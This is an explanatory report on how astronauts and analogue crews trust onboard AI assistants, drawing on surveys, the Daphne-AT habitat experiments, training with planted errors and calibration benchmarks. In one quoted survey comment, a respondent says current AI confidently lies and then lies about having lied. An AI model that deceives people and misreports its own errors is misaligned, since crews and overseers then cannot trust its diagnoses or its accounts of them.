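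Every respondent wanted to help develop and train the AI they would fly with. Anderson recommends that the AI train alongside the crew, as crewmates assigned to the same flight do. Respondents could easily say they wanted to help, though, because saying so didn't commit them to any work. Anderson proposes asking astronauts in future how deeply they want to be involved and at what stage, which would show more about how they weigh this work against the rest of their training.

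### How far the results apply

Anderson gives a margin of error of ±17.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. She calculates it with a standard formula:

E = Z × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The number of people who finished, n, is 25, and the number she contacted, N, is 123. She sets p, the share of people giving a particular answer, at 0.5 because that produces the widest margin. The first square root is then 0.1, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.196. The second square root, about 0.896, narrows the margin because the 25 people make up a fifth of the group. Multiplying 0.196 by 0.896 gives 0.176, or 17.6 percentage points.

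If Anderson had drawn those 25 people at random, a result of 60% would suggest a true figure of roughly 42% to 78% among all 123. But they chose whether to respond, and Anderson acknowledges that people with strong opinions or a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to answer, and people with full training schedules less likely. The formula for the range can't correct for this because it accounts only for chance variation in random sampling.

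Self-selection could have skewed this result considerably. In the survey, 21 of 25 respondents (84%) wanted fully explainable decisions. If only half of the 98 people who did not finish the survey also want them, the figure for all 123 is 57%. Since the views of those 98 are unknown, the true figure could in principle be anywhere from 17% to 97%.

The margin is also for astronauts and analogue astronauts combined. The analogue office accounted for 41% of the people Anderson contacted, but 63% of respondents had analogue experience and only about 30%, or eight people, had flown in space. For those eight alone, the margin would be about 35 points either way, before any correction for the small size of the astronaut office. Anderson reports the groups together, so the results could easily hide a difference between people who have flown and people who have not. Analogue crews experience confinement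 and delayed messages, but they do not depend on a life-support system that could kill them if the AI misjudged it.

Anderson cites the respondents' range of experience as support for applying the results to the whole group. This is weak support, because a varied set of volunteers may still differ from the people who ignored the invitation. Her claim that the sample is adequate for exploring the subject and developing requirements is better supported. The lopsided results are the most informative. Even so, if 12 of the 123 had no wish to help develop the AI, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

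### Disagreements in the written comments

Anderson calls her scenarios discrete choice tasks, which normally make people choose between packages of features. Her respondents instead answered a separate question about each feature, so they could ask for very high reliability, full explanations and a permanent override without giving anything up. Some considered the trade-offs in their written comments. She prints 20 of the comments. Software classed 70% of the comments as neutral, but they include some sharp disagreements.

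Respondents disagreed about whether the AI must explain itself. One pointed out that full explanations may be impossible, even in theory, for some of the best-performing systems, and would be more comfortable with an AI that had been shown to outperform humans, even if it couldn't explain every decision. Another thought an AI assistant would be useful in emergencies, but only if it could fully explain its suggestions and how it had worked through the problem.

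A crew has good reason to follow an AI's advice if the AI has performed well in tests that resemble the fault. Engineers can stage a broken scrubber many times on the ground and count how often the AI finds the cause. They cannot do this for a failure nobody has foreseen, and in that case an explanation might help the crew notice that the AI's answer is wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help people catch errors, because a survey of preferences cannot show this.

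Two respondents suggested that the timing of an explanation matters. One wrote that speed is often essential in an emergency, but that once the ship is safe, the crew needs to understand what happened. The other proposed keeping brief records during urgent decisions and producing a fuller explanation later. This would suit the hull puncture, since the crew would not stop to read a detailed argument while air was escaping. However, an explanation the AI writes afterwards may not match how it reached its decision.

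The respondents also disagreed about whether an AI can earn trust at all. Several thought it could by training with the crew. One of them expected trust to grow slowly as astronauts watched the AI make decisions in simulated missions, and noted that people now fully trust other autonomous technologies that once made them nervous.

Another respondent objected that current AI confidently tells lies, then lies about having lied. A human who behaved that way would be taken off the flight early in training. This respondent thought that an AI, like a human crewmate, must earn absolute trust, but that its lack of conscientiousness prevents this. The respondent argued that people who make a mistake usually feel bad and try to improve, but an AI can only imitate that feeling, so a crew can never trust it to learn and improve.

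A crewmate's remorse is useful to the crew mainly because it tends to change how the crewmate behaves. An AI's apology is poor evidence that it will do better next time, but engineers can improve software that feels nothing. Astronauts already rely on docking software that has no conscience, because engineers have tested it and it has worked. An AI's lack of remorse is a stronger objection to trusting it if nobody can correct it during the voyage.

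That could be a problem with a frozen model, an AI that engineers stop changing before flight. One respondent called for a frozen model because AI systems typically keep changing in response to human feedback. Freezing the model keeps the copy aboard identical to the one on the ground, which engineers can use for checks and simulations. On STS-3, Jack Lousma's simulator did not match the Shuttle in this way.

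However, a frozen model may make the same mistake in the eighth month that it made in the second, unless engineers test a new version and send it to the ship. They could at least try to reproduce the mistake on an identical copy. Anderson's own design framework assumes that the AI will keep learning during the mission and check itself at intervals, such as weekly or after each update. Those checks could miss changes in behaviour that their test cases don't cover.

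Another respondent cited an old IBM maxim that a computer cannot be held accountable and therefore cannot make a decision. Anderson opens her dissertation with a version from a 1979 training manual that covers only management decisions. If the maxim applied to every decision, it would rule out the software that stopped the space station's ventilation during the 2015 ammonia alarm. A more workable rule would make a particular person answerable for what the AI is allowed to do.

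Other comments were about what to do if the AI fails. An engineer who works with shipboard systems that are 20 to 40 years old wanted human engineers to stay involved so that they don't lose their knowledge and experience. Another respondent asked what would happen if the micrometeorite in the last scenario, the survey's most urgent case for using AI, hit the AI's server and all its backups. This respondent wanted clear procedures for working without the AI.

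### Interviews at the European Astronaut Centre

The interviews that Bensch and colleagues presented at SpaceCHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction in space, give more of the reasoning behind such preferences. The team interviewed three astronauts and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists at the European Space Agency's astronaut centre for about half an hour each. The astronauts had spent a combined total of about 900 days in space. The researchers chose participants for their expertise and found them through professional networks, so the interviews are better for identifying concerns than for estimating how many astronauts share them.

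The participants wanted a flexible, reliable assistant that could work offline and combine speech with visual information. On reliability, a human-factors engineer said that things in space have to work "ten times out of ten". An instructor would start with AI in a supporting role and keep it out of safety-critical settings such as spacewalks until its answers were really reliable. However, every remark that Bensch and colleagues quote on this theme comes from an engineer, an instructor or a scientist, while the astronauts they quote talk about control and displays.

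One astronaut wanted all the data and functions available locally, without having to ask mission control to change what appeared in the visor. Another warned that an astronaut waiting for a voice to reply can lose track of what is happening around them. A third imagined asking for a route map in the helmet display and telling the assistant to remove it when it got in the way. These are requests for a tool that does what the astronaut tells it to, much like the assistant role that Anderson's respondents preferred.

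What people wanted from an AI depended on how far the crew would be from Earth. One instructor was sure that a crew on a spacewalk outside the International Space Station would always rather talk to their capcom, the person in mission control who speaks to the crew, because they know each other and have trained together. Putting an AI between them would only add a risk of misunderstanding. Another instructor thought a crew on Mars probably would need an assistant, since mission control could not answer in real time. A crew on Mars might therefore accept an AI even if they would have good reason to ignore it near Earth.

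Many participants disliked assistants that act too much like people. One scientist found them "super creepy", and an engineer preferred a voice that sounded like a computer. He thought it would feel wrong for an AI to read his heart rate and change its tone to calm him, but said he might get used to it. He expected some astronauts to enjoy regular jokes and others to want terse, military-style instructions.

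Some of these wishes conflict. Bensch and colleagues note that a more flexible assistant may give more wrong or unexpected answers, and that an offline one may have fewer sources to justify its advice. An instructor suggested that an AI could learn during training which step an astronaut finds difficult, then show a video of that astronaut doing it correctly when the step came up in flight. This could work with a frozen model if the ship carried the training records as data.

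The researchers recommend that assistants give their sources, reasoning and level of confidence, so that astronauts neither rely on them too much nor dismiss good advice. They are also developing an assistant called CORE, and they rate its design favourably on all four of their requirements. Their stake in CORE is a reason to wait for tests before accepting that it provides what the participants said they needed, but it doesn't undermine what the participants said.

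### What people say and what they do

People's opinions of a system are often a poor guide to how much they will use it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. On average, trust and dependence were quite weakly correlated across people. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use.

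Experienced pilots show a similar gap. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators handled four simulated flying tasks at once. They could switch on automation for any task, on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. They completed four trials of about five minutes each and filled in the Jian scale after each one.

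Neither participants' scores on the scale nor their general tendency to trust automation predicted how long they left the automation on. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, and more likely to turn on automation on their own initiative for tasks that needed continuous attention. With only 17 people, Ranes and colleagues could have missed a modest link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to notice a difference in reliability. Still, the results suggest that an astronaut's workload during an emergency could affect her use of AI more than the opinion of it she gave in a survey.

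People may also follow an adviser they have reason to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI. For one group, the AI argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students saw the correct answer each time. These students rated their AI as less reliable than did students whose AI had been right. Yet on the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, it persuaded them 61% of the time.

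Ratings and behaviour mostly rose and fell together across the team's four experiments. A crew that had trained with its AI for years would also know it far better than these students did. But the unreliable AI had much less influence when Jones and colleagues repeated the test with questions that people had answered correctly and very confidently, changing their minds only 21% of the time. A crew facing an unforeseen failure on the way to Mars is unlikely to be that sure of its own diagnosis.

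## What happened when simulated crews worked with an AI assistant?

Some of the most direct evidence about crews and diagnostic software comes from Daphne-AT, an experimental AI assistant that helps people detect, diagnose and fix spacecraft anomalies. A team at Texas A&M University tested it on students in a laboratory, then on crews in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days as if on a space mission. The students solved more anomalies, and solved them faster, with the assistant. The team did not detect any improvement in speed among the HERA crews.

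### How Daphne-AT works

Daniel Selva, the aerospace engineer who leads the Daphne project, has worked on it since 2018. In an interview for This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), he called Daphne a testbed for studying how people and software work together and said the team had not aimed to build the most advanced AI possible.

The assistant uses live readings from the habitat's life-support system, which NASA software simulates, and a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, describes a graph of several hundred items and links, taken largely from procedures HERA crews already used. The graph connects each piece of equipment to the anomalies that can affect it, and each anomaly to the procedure for fixing it.

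Researchers can stage a failure of the carbon dioxide removal assembly, or scrubber, for example, by changing the simulated readings without altering the real air. Daphne-AT compares each reading with its normal range and alerts the crew when carbon dioxide is too high. It then looks for known anomalies whose typical pattern of readings matches the data. High carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity together can mean that the scrubber has failed, so the assistant suggests this as a likely cause. It retrieves the procedure for that failure, and a crew member carries it out on the equipment.

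The crew can also ask questions about equipment, normal readings, anomalies and procedures. Early versions could answer only the types of question that programmers had prepared for. The team later switched to a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, but most answers still come from the knowledge graph, which Selva says helps limit invented answers.

Daphne-AT can recognize a fault by its signature only if somebody has already entered that fault in the graph. The version used in HERA in 2021 also could not take in what the crew saw. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. A crew member could tell which it was by looking at the filter, but could not tell the assistant. The team was developing a version that would ask the crew to inspect the filter, combine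 their findings with the sensor data and update its diagnosis.

### The laboratory study

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) recruited 12 people with technical or scientific backgrounds and an average age of about 25. Each person tried to fix five life-support faults in each of two sessions, one with the assistant and one without. They made the repairs in a virtual 3D model of the HERA habitat, using the same procedures as HERA crews.

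With Daphne-AT, participants correctly identified, diagnosed and fixed an average of 4.1 out of five faults, compared with 2.7 without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would occur in only about two in a thousand such experiments. Average workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, fell from 66.0 to 45.5. Texas A&M Engineering reports that participants also worked faster with the assistant.

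On another questionnaire, participants rated their awareness of the situation slightly higher, but the change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More than 70% of participants, or at least nine of the 12, considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy.

In the session without the assistant, Selva says, the students had a manual of about 10 pages that explained the equipment, its typical anomalies and the fixes. So the study compared software that finds the right procedure with a document that newcomers had to search themselves under time pressure. It is not surprising that the software helped, but the size of the benefit is impressive, with the share of faults solved rising from 54% to 82%.

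### The HERA missions

HERA's crew members were working professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses. In the first mission with Daphne-AT, from October to December 2021, each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again with the assistant for half of them. Selva and colleagues measured how fully the crew resolved each fault and how long it took.

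Texas A&M Engineering reports that, across the HERA missions, Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long crews took to resolve anomalies. Selva said the laboratory and HERA results differed widely, and called this one of the project's main surprises.

Sources give different counts of the people who took part in the HERA work, probably because one covers a single study and the other covers two. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports on four missions and 16 people, while Texas A&M Engineering describes eight crews of four, or 32 people. Selva says his team ran two studies in HERA, and NASA groups HERA missions into campaigns of four, according to Space Center Houston's *HERA Groundlink*. The first study was in Campaign 6, whose last crew entered the habitat in January 2023 (NASA, 2023).

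Josan's 16 people therefore appear to be the crews of Campaign 6, and the 32 appear to include crews from a second campaign. Space Daily reported that NASA planned four more missions for 2024, which could be the second campaign, but neither account of Daphne-AT names it.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the assistant had no effect. If Josan and colleagues used a standard test for comparing each person's two sessions, the improvement in the number of faults solved in the laboratory was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. By a rough calculation, the HERA missions would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size on solving times, even among 16 people working alone. They would have missed an effect half as large about four times in ten with 16 people, and about one time in ten with 32.

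The group sessions were less likely to detect an effect, because each crew counts as one result regardless of size. With eight crews, they would miss even an effect as large as the one in the laboratory about one time in five. So the HERA missions are good evidence that individual professionals didn't benefit nearly as much as the students did, but a smaller benefit is still possible, especially for crews working together.

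### Did the HERA crews trust the assistant less?

One explanation would be that the professionals trusted Daphne-AT less and ignored it. The team gave the Jian scale to participants in both settings, and Josan reports these averages, each with its standard error, a measure of how far the average might be off by chance:

| Setting | People | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
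| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working in groups | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

People working alone in HERA scored 4.72 points lower than the students. To judge whether that gap means anything, we can combine the two standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

√(2.83² + 3.03²) ≈ 4.15

The 4.72-point gap is only about 1.1 times the combined error, and researchers usually look for about twice. If professionals and students in general trusted the assistant equally, samples this small would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with students' trust being anywhere from about 4 points lower than professionals' to 13 points higher. Selva also says the team saw no significant difference in trust between the two groups as a whole.

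The same calculation does not work for the two HERA scores because they come from the same 16 people. Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how consistently each person's score rose from the individual sessions to the group ones. If people who gave high scores alone also tended strongly to give high scores in groups, the rise of 4.65 points could easily be significant. But in the first mission, at least, the group sessions came later and used harder faults, so a real increase in trust might have come from more experience with the assistant, greater need for it, or seeing crewmates use it.

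The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. They are too high to be averages on the scale's range of 1 to 7, so they must be totals of some kind. Josan's summary does not explain how she calculated them, and the meaning of 30.67 depends heavily on the method:

| Possible method | Possible scores | Score for answering 4 to everything | What 30.67 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all 12 ratings, after reversing the five for distrust | 12 to 84 | 48 | Clear distrust |
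| Add only the seven trust ratings | 7 to 49 | 28 | Slight trust |
| Add the trust ratings and subtract the distrust ratings | −28 to 44 | 8 | Strong trust |

The first method seems unlikely, since most of the students called the assistant reliable and trustworthy. The other two are plausible. So we can use these numbers to compare the groups, but not to tell how much either group trusted Daphne-AT.

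People also varied widely around these averages. A standard error of 3.03 among 16 people implies a standard deviation of about 12 points, more than twice the gap between the laboratory and HERA. Selva noticed these differences too, including a couple of pilots who were more reluctant than others to use the assistant. In a crew of four, one person's attitude could matter more than the average.

### Why the assistant helped students more than crews

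Selva's team is still working out why the results differed. He points first to training and experience. HERA's professional crew members had 45 days to get to know the assistant and the habitat's equipment, while the students had about two hours. If the HERA crews could fix most faults quickly without help, the assistant couldn't save them much time.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Extra practice should also have made the crews faster at using Daphne-AT, so a longer stay in the habitat could have widened the gap between sessions with and without it. Experience explains the result only if it helped people more when they worked without the assistant than with it.

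The second difference is what people used when they didn't have Daphne-AT. HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, adapted from space operations such as those on the International Space Station, that listed anomalies with their signatures, causes and procedures. A crew member who saw high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity could find that pattern and go straight to the procedure for the removal assembly.

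For a known fault, the chart does much the same job as the knowledge graph, and may do it faster because it fits on a single sheet. Selva hypothesizes that people with such a chart probably don't need an assistant for simple or recurring anomalies. This is the most convincing explanation because it would apply to a crew with any level of trust or experience. It also suggests that the students in the laboratory may have benefited from a direct link between symptoms and procedures, which a good paper chart could also have given them.

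Selva expects assistants to be more useful for complex or unknown anomalies, where no chart has the answer. The HERA missions tested this only in part. The crews' group sessions used more complex faults, and the team has tried adding simultaneous failures or failures that trigger others. But four people sharing the work may need less help than one person, so complexity could still matter even if the assistant didn't benefit groups.

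The HERA experiments could provide even less evidence about unknown anomalies, which are the failures a Mars crew would most need help with. Daphne-AT diagnoses faults by matching them to signatures in its graph, and a fault nobody foresaw has no signature there. In an earlier project update, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva, Dutta and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype's detection and diagnosis methods were still relatively unsophisticated.

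The assistant, Daphne-AT, may also have been less convenient to use in HERA than in the laboratory. The researchers had planned for people to talk to it, but speech recognition worked much worse in HERA, probably because of echoes. It confused words such as "two" and "too". Crew members with their hands inside equipment also needed to speak to the assistant without pressing anything, and the team had not provided a way to do this. Dutta and colleagues dropped the natural-language interface for Campaign 6. Selva describes the tool as the same in both settings, so these problems may have made little difference to the results, but a crew member in the middle of a repair might well have preferred a chart on the wall to a screen across the room.

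These differences all occurred together, so the existing data can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate them fairly easily by giving some students the emergency chart and others the manual. If the students with the chart did as well alone as with Daphne-AT, the chart would explain most of the difference. If they still did much better with the assistant, experience would be the more likely explanation. A third group could work on faults that are in neither the chart nor the graph, with an assistant that can take in their observations.

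A newer AI might do better on that last test than the 2021 version of Daphne-AT could have. In August 2025, Selva thought language models had almost solved the problem of communicating with an assistant, but that reliable reasoning about faults would need another generation of AI. General-purpose models have since improved quickly. But a model that can reason about unfamiliar faults can also give a persuasive wrong answer about them, which was less likely with a system that only looked up procedures.

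### What crews can learn from an assistant that is nearly always right

The assistant nearly always gave the right answer in these experiments, and Selva's team did not vary its accuracy. Selva says trust began at different levels for different people but tended to grow fairly quickly. That growth was reasonable given the assistant's record, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the crews' trust was calibrated. People who accepted every recommendation unthinkingly would have got about the same results as people who checked each one carefully, and would have finished sooner.

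The crew members also learned less about the assistant than they may have thought. In the first HERA mission, it helped each of them with six faults, three while working alone and three as part of the group. Even if it was right all six times, that would not show it was reliable enough to depend on. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting all six right, but one that is right only 61% of the time still has about a 5% chance.

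Everyone in HERA also knew that the danger was not real. Researchers can make the carbon dioxide reading climb, but they can't let the gas build up. Selva acknowledges that this makes a difference, though it isn't obvious how. Fear might make a crew check the advice more carefully or accept the first plausible answer. The US Army aviators were willing to accept automation under high workload, which suggests that pressure could increase reliance, but they weren't in danger either.

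A real Mars crew may also wait longer for help from the ground. According to NASA, communication delays in the 2024 HERA missions grew to five minutes by the time the crew "neared" Mars, compared with up to 22 minutes each way on a real voyage. If someone on the ground replied promptly, a HERA crew with a slow-moving fault could get an answer to a question within about 15 minutes. On a real voyage, the same exchange near Mars could take three times as long.

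Analogue missions are better at exposing practical problems. Early testing in the habitat revealed the trouble with echoes and occupied hands, either of which could have made a correct diagnosis useless in an emergency. HERA also lets researchers see how people use an assistant when they are confined and have other work to do. In *NASA's Human Research Program*, Schwanbeck lists trust in onboard assistants and the real-time calibration of that trust among the subjects NASA's autonomy research covers there.

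### Practising with planted errors

Trainers could teach a crew more about an assistant's limits by setting it up to give some wrong answers. In the carbon dioxide scenario, they might have it report a fault in the removal assembly when the cause is a faulty sensor. The crew would then have a reason to check the reading against a second sensor before taking the unit apart. Afterwards, the trainers could show them which clues they had missed.

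Researchers would need to score the crew's handling of right and wrong advice separately, since a crew could catch every planted error by rejecting all advice. They would also need to plant many errors. If a crew catches all of three planted errors, its true catch rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10 out of 10, the lower limit is 74%, and it takes about 30 out of 30 to reach 90%. HERA's schedule of 12 scenarios per mission, six of them with the assistant, would not be enough.

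If the assistant is wrong in one drill out of five but only once in a hundred times during the voyage, a crew that learned its habits in the drills might reject a lot of good advice. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling the crew that the drills deliberately include extra errors, and by teaching checks that suit each type of fault. A check such as looking at the filter makes sense however often the assistant is wrong, as long as there is time.

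The planted errors should also resemble the ones the AI makes. Errors that trainers invent may be too obvious, or wrong in ways that the AI never is. If the model is frozen, engineers could run the same version through thousands of simulated faults on the ground, collect its mistakes and use them in training. This training still would not prepare a crew for a mistake that never came up in the simulations, but it might at least give them the habit of asking what evidence would prove the diagnosis wrong.

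Experiments give some reason to doubt that seeing an AI make errors is enough to stop people from relying on it too much. In the Jones team's study, some students had an AI that was repeatedly wrong. Their experience was close to practice with planted errors, although the study wasn't meant as training. They rated the AI as less reliable, but it still often persuaded them when they were unsure.

Results on trust are also mixed. Selva recalls that in later studies, trust rose and fell with Daphne's accuracy. But in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy had no significant effect on trust.

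In the Jones study, the unreliable AI had much less influence on people who were right and very confident. People who know the subject well may need little warning about the AI, because they can see for themselves that its answer is wrong. Trainers could therefore try having a Mars crew practise fault diagnosis without the assistant as well as with it. This would take up scarce time, and it would help least with unforeseen failures, which nobody knows how to practise.

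The effect of a single training course before launch might also fade. A crew could spend months on the way to Mars getting correct answers from the AI about routine matters and gradually stop checking them. Trainers could plant errors during the voyage too, but a false diagnosis of a real life-support system would be dangerous, and it might lead the crew to suspect a genuine alarm was another drill. The ship would need a separate simulator, which Mir lacked, or a training mode that nobody could mistake for real operation.

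### NASA's year-long Mars simulation

HERA's 45-day missions are too short to show how trust changes over the months of a Mars voyage. NASA also runs a much longer simulation, the Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA), in which four volunteers live in a 3D-printed habitat in Houston as if on the surface of Mars. Its second mission ended on October 31, 2026, after 378 days.

NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026) describes simulated Marswalks, habitat maintenance, crop growing, and the remote operation of a rover and a drone, but mentions no AI assistant. The crew worked with communication delays as long as those on a real Mars mission, and NASA planned equipment failures among the mission's stresses. The mission could therefore show how a crew copes with faults when help is slow to arrive, which would be a useful baseline for judging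 what an assistant adds. NASA says some of the data could help it build decision-support systems for crews working with long delays.

Even after more than a year of waiting for replies from the ground, Ellen Ellis, the mission's medical officer, said the most important thing she learned was that a future Mars crew needs a highly integrated ground team. One volunteer's view can't settle how much a crew could do alone with a good AI.

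Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest CHAPEA as a place to test an onboard system for investigating anomalies. Their prototype can send a robot or ask a crew member to inspect a suspected hazard, revise its list of possible causes, and propose a response for the crew to authorize. It could therefore use physical evidence that the first Daphne-AT could not take in. So far the team has shown that the parts work together, but not that the system improves diagnoses. In a habitat study, the researchers could measure diagnostic accuracy, workload and decision quality along with trust. They also plan to test what the system does when evidence is missing, late or contradictory.

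*COSMIC* (2026), by researchers at the University of Kent, describes a generative AI companion used in an analogue mission and meant to support the crew's emotional well-being. A crew could find such a companion comforting and still have no reason to believe what it said about a scrubber. But months of friendly conversation might also make people less likely to question a diagnosis delivered in the same voice. Testing that would require a mission long enough for the crew to grow attached to the assistant, with a wrong diagnosis late in the mission.

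A year-long mission could include such a test, but each mission has a crew of only four, so it would take eight missions to match the number of people who used Daphne-AT in HERA. Researchers could learn more from each crew by staging many faults over the year and varying the assistant's accuracy. They would also need to tell the volunteers beforehand that some of its advice might be wrong, which a real crew should know too.

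## What should the AI say about its reasons, its confidence and its mistakes?

An onboard AI that recommends a repair can also give its reasons and state how sure it is. Most people in Anderson's survey wanted full explanations. Dutta and colleagues, from the team behind Daphne-AT, tested whether explanations help people diagnose simulated spacecraft anomalies. They randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations of the assistant's recommendations and one without.

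People performed better, trusted the assistant more, felt more aware of the situation and were more confident in their answers when the assistant gave explanations. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust.

If trust were well calibrated, people would trust an assistant that was usually right more than one that was often wrong. The researchers detected an effect of explanations on trust, but did not detect an effect of accuracy. If the same thing happened on a ship, designers could raise a crew's trust in a poor diagnostic system by adding explanations.

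Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since people diagnosed better with explanations. But a rise in average trust doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because trust would also rise if explanations made wrong advice as convincing as right advice.

The experiment was also too small to show that accuracy has no effect on trust. Everyone worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. Each person used only one level of accuracy, however, so that comparison is between groups of about ten different people. Suppose trust scores varied as much from person to person as they did in HERA, where the standard deviation was about 12 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of ten would be:

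12 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 5.4

The gap between the groups would then have to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant. That is more than twice the gap between the students and the HERA crews working alone.

### When trust does follow reliability

Larger experiments have found that people trust a decision aid more when it is more reliable. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a series of pictures, then tested their memory in 40 rounds. In each round, a person picked the picture they remembered from a pair, saw a recommendation from a decision aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid. After the last round, trust averaged 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 among people whose aid was right 70% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%.

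The ratings also show how trust changed from one round to the next:

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust nearly three times as much as right advice raised it. Trust in an aid that was right nine times out of ten would still rise overall. Errors also lowered trust less when they did no harm. Trust fell by 5.0 points when bad advice led people to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the same kind of advice. A crew that happens to catch a wrong diagnosis should lower its trust in the AI as much as if the diagnosis had led it to dismantle a working pump.

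These participants also filled in a version of the Jian scale, and the 90% group scored about 14 points higher than the 70% group. If the true difference were that large relative to the spread of scores, an experiment with ten people per group would still miss it about six times out of ten, so Dutta and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect.

People can adjust their trust only in response to errors they find out about. Yang and colleagues gave participants feedback after every round, but a crew that replaces a valve and a filter together may never learn which one was faulty.

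Experts can sometimes spot an AI's errors themselves. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 physicians each diagnose 40 simulated lung cases with help from a conversational AI. Every physician used a more reliable and a less reliable version, and average trust was 4.66 out of 5 for the first and 2.72 for the second. The exact figures call for some caution because the reported spread around 4.66 is almost the widest possible on a scale of 1 to 5, which would mean that nearly every rating was a 5 or a 1.

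The format of the explanations changed trust too, from 3.02 for a table to 4.17 for highlighted text, but it had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. The physicians were right at least 95% of the time with every format, so the study had little room to detect an improvement. Still, it provides no evidence that highlighted text, the most trusted format, led to better diagnoses. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of 28 clinicians, also reports that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

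Explanations do not guarantee trust, even when the AI is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared an explainable AI with a scoring rule that doctors already use. The 121 clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the rule but trusted it less, and asked for more in-person tests to confirm its advice. The AI made no errors in the study, but the clinicians didn't know that, so it was reasonable for them to check.

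### Trust and ease of use

Crews may also trust software partly because they like using it. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski at NASA's Ames Research Center studied Playbook, a tool that would let astronauts plan their own day instead of waiting for flight controllers. Thirty-one people, who had little planning experience on average, used it to fit 24 activities into a crew timetable. Playbook marked an activity in red if it broke a constraint.

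Average trust on the Jian scale was 5.94 out of 7. Trust correlated strongly with how attractive (0.69), dependable (0.67) and efficient (0.64) people found the tool. It did not correlate significantly with their general tendency to trust automation, their workload or their planning experience.

Playbook worked equally reliably for everyone, so the experiment could not show whether trust would fall if the tool missed a broken constraint. It also could not show that ease of use caused trust. People filled in both questionnaires at the end, and both asked about dependability, so some overlap in the answers was likely.

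Marquez and colleagues suggest that user-friendly features might help calibrate trust. That would work if the features made the tool's limits easier to see. Playbook's red marks let a user check whether a particular activity really breaks a constraint. An attractive layout wouldn't help users judge the tool's reliability, because a tool that missed half the conflicts could have the same layout.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

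Assistants built on language models can state their confidence as a percentage. These percentages are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the diagnoses given 80% confidence are right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the results. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Random guessing among four answers, with an honest confidence of 25%, would average 0.1875.

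Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The researchers emphasize that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but they base this on comparing the two leading models, whose scores were the same to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, not just calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which is clearer evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ.

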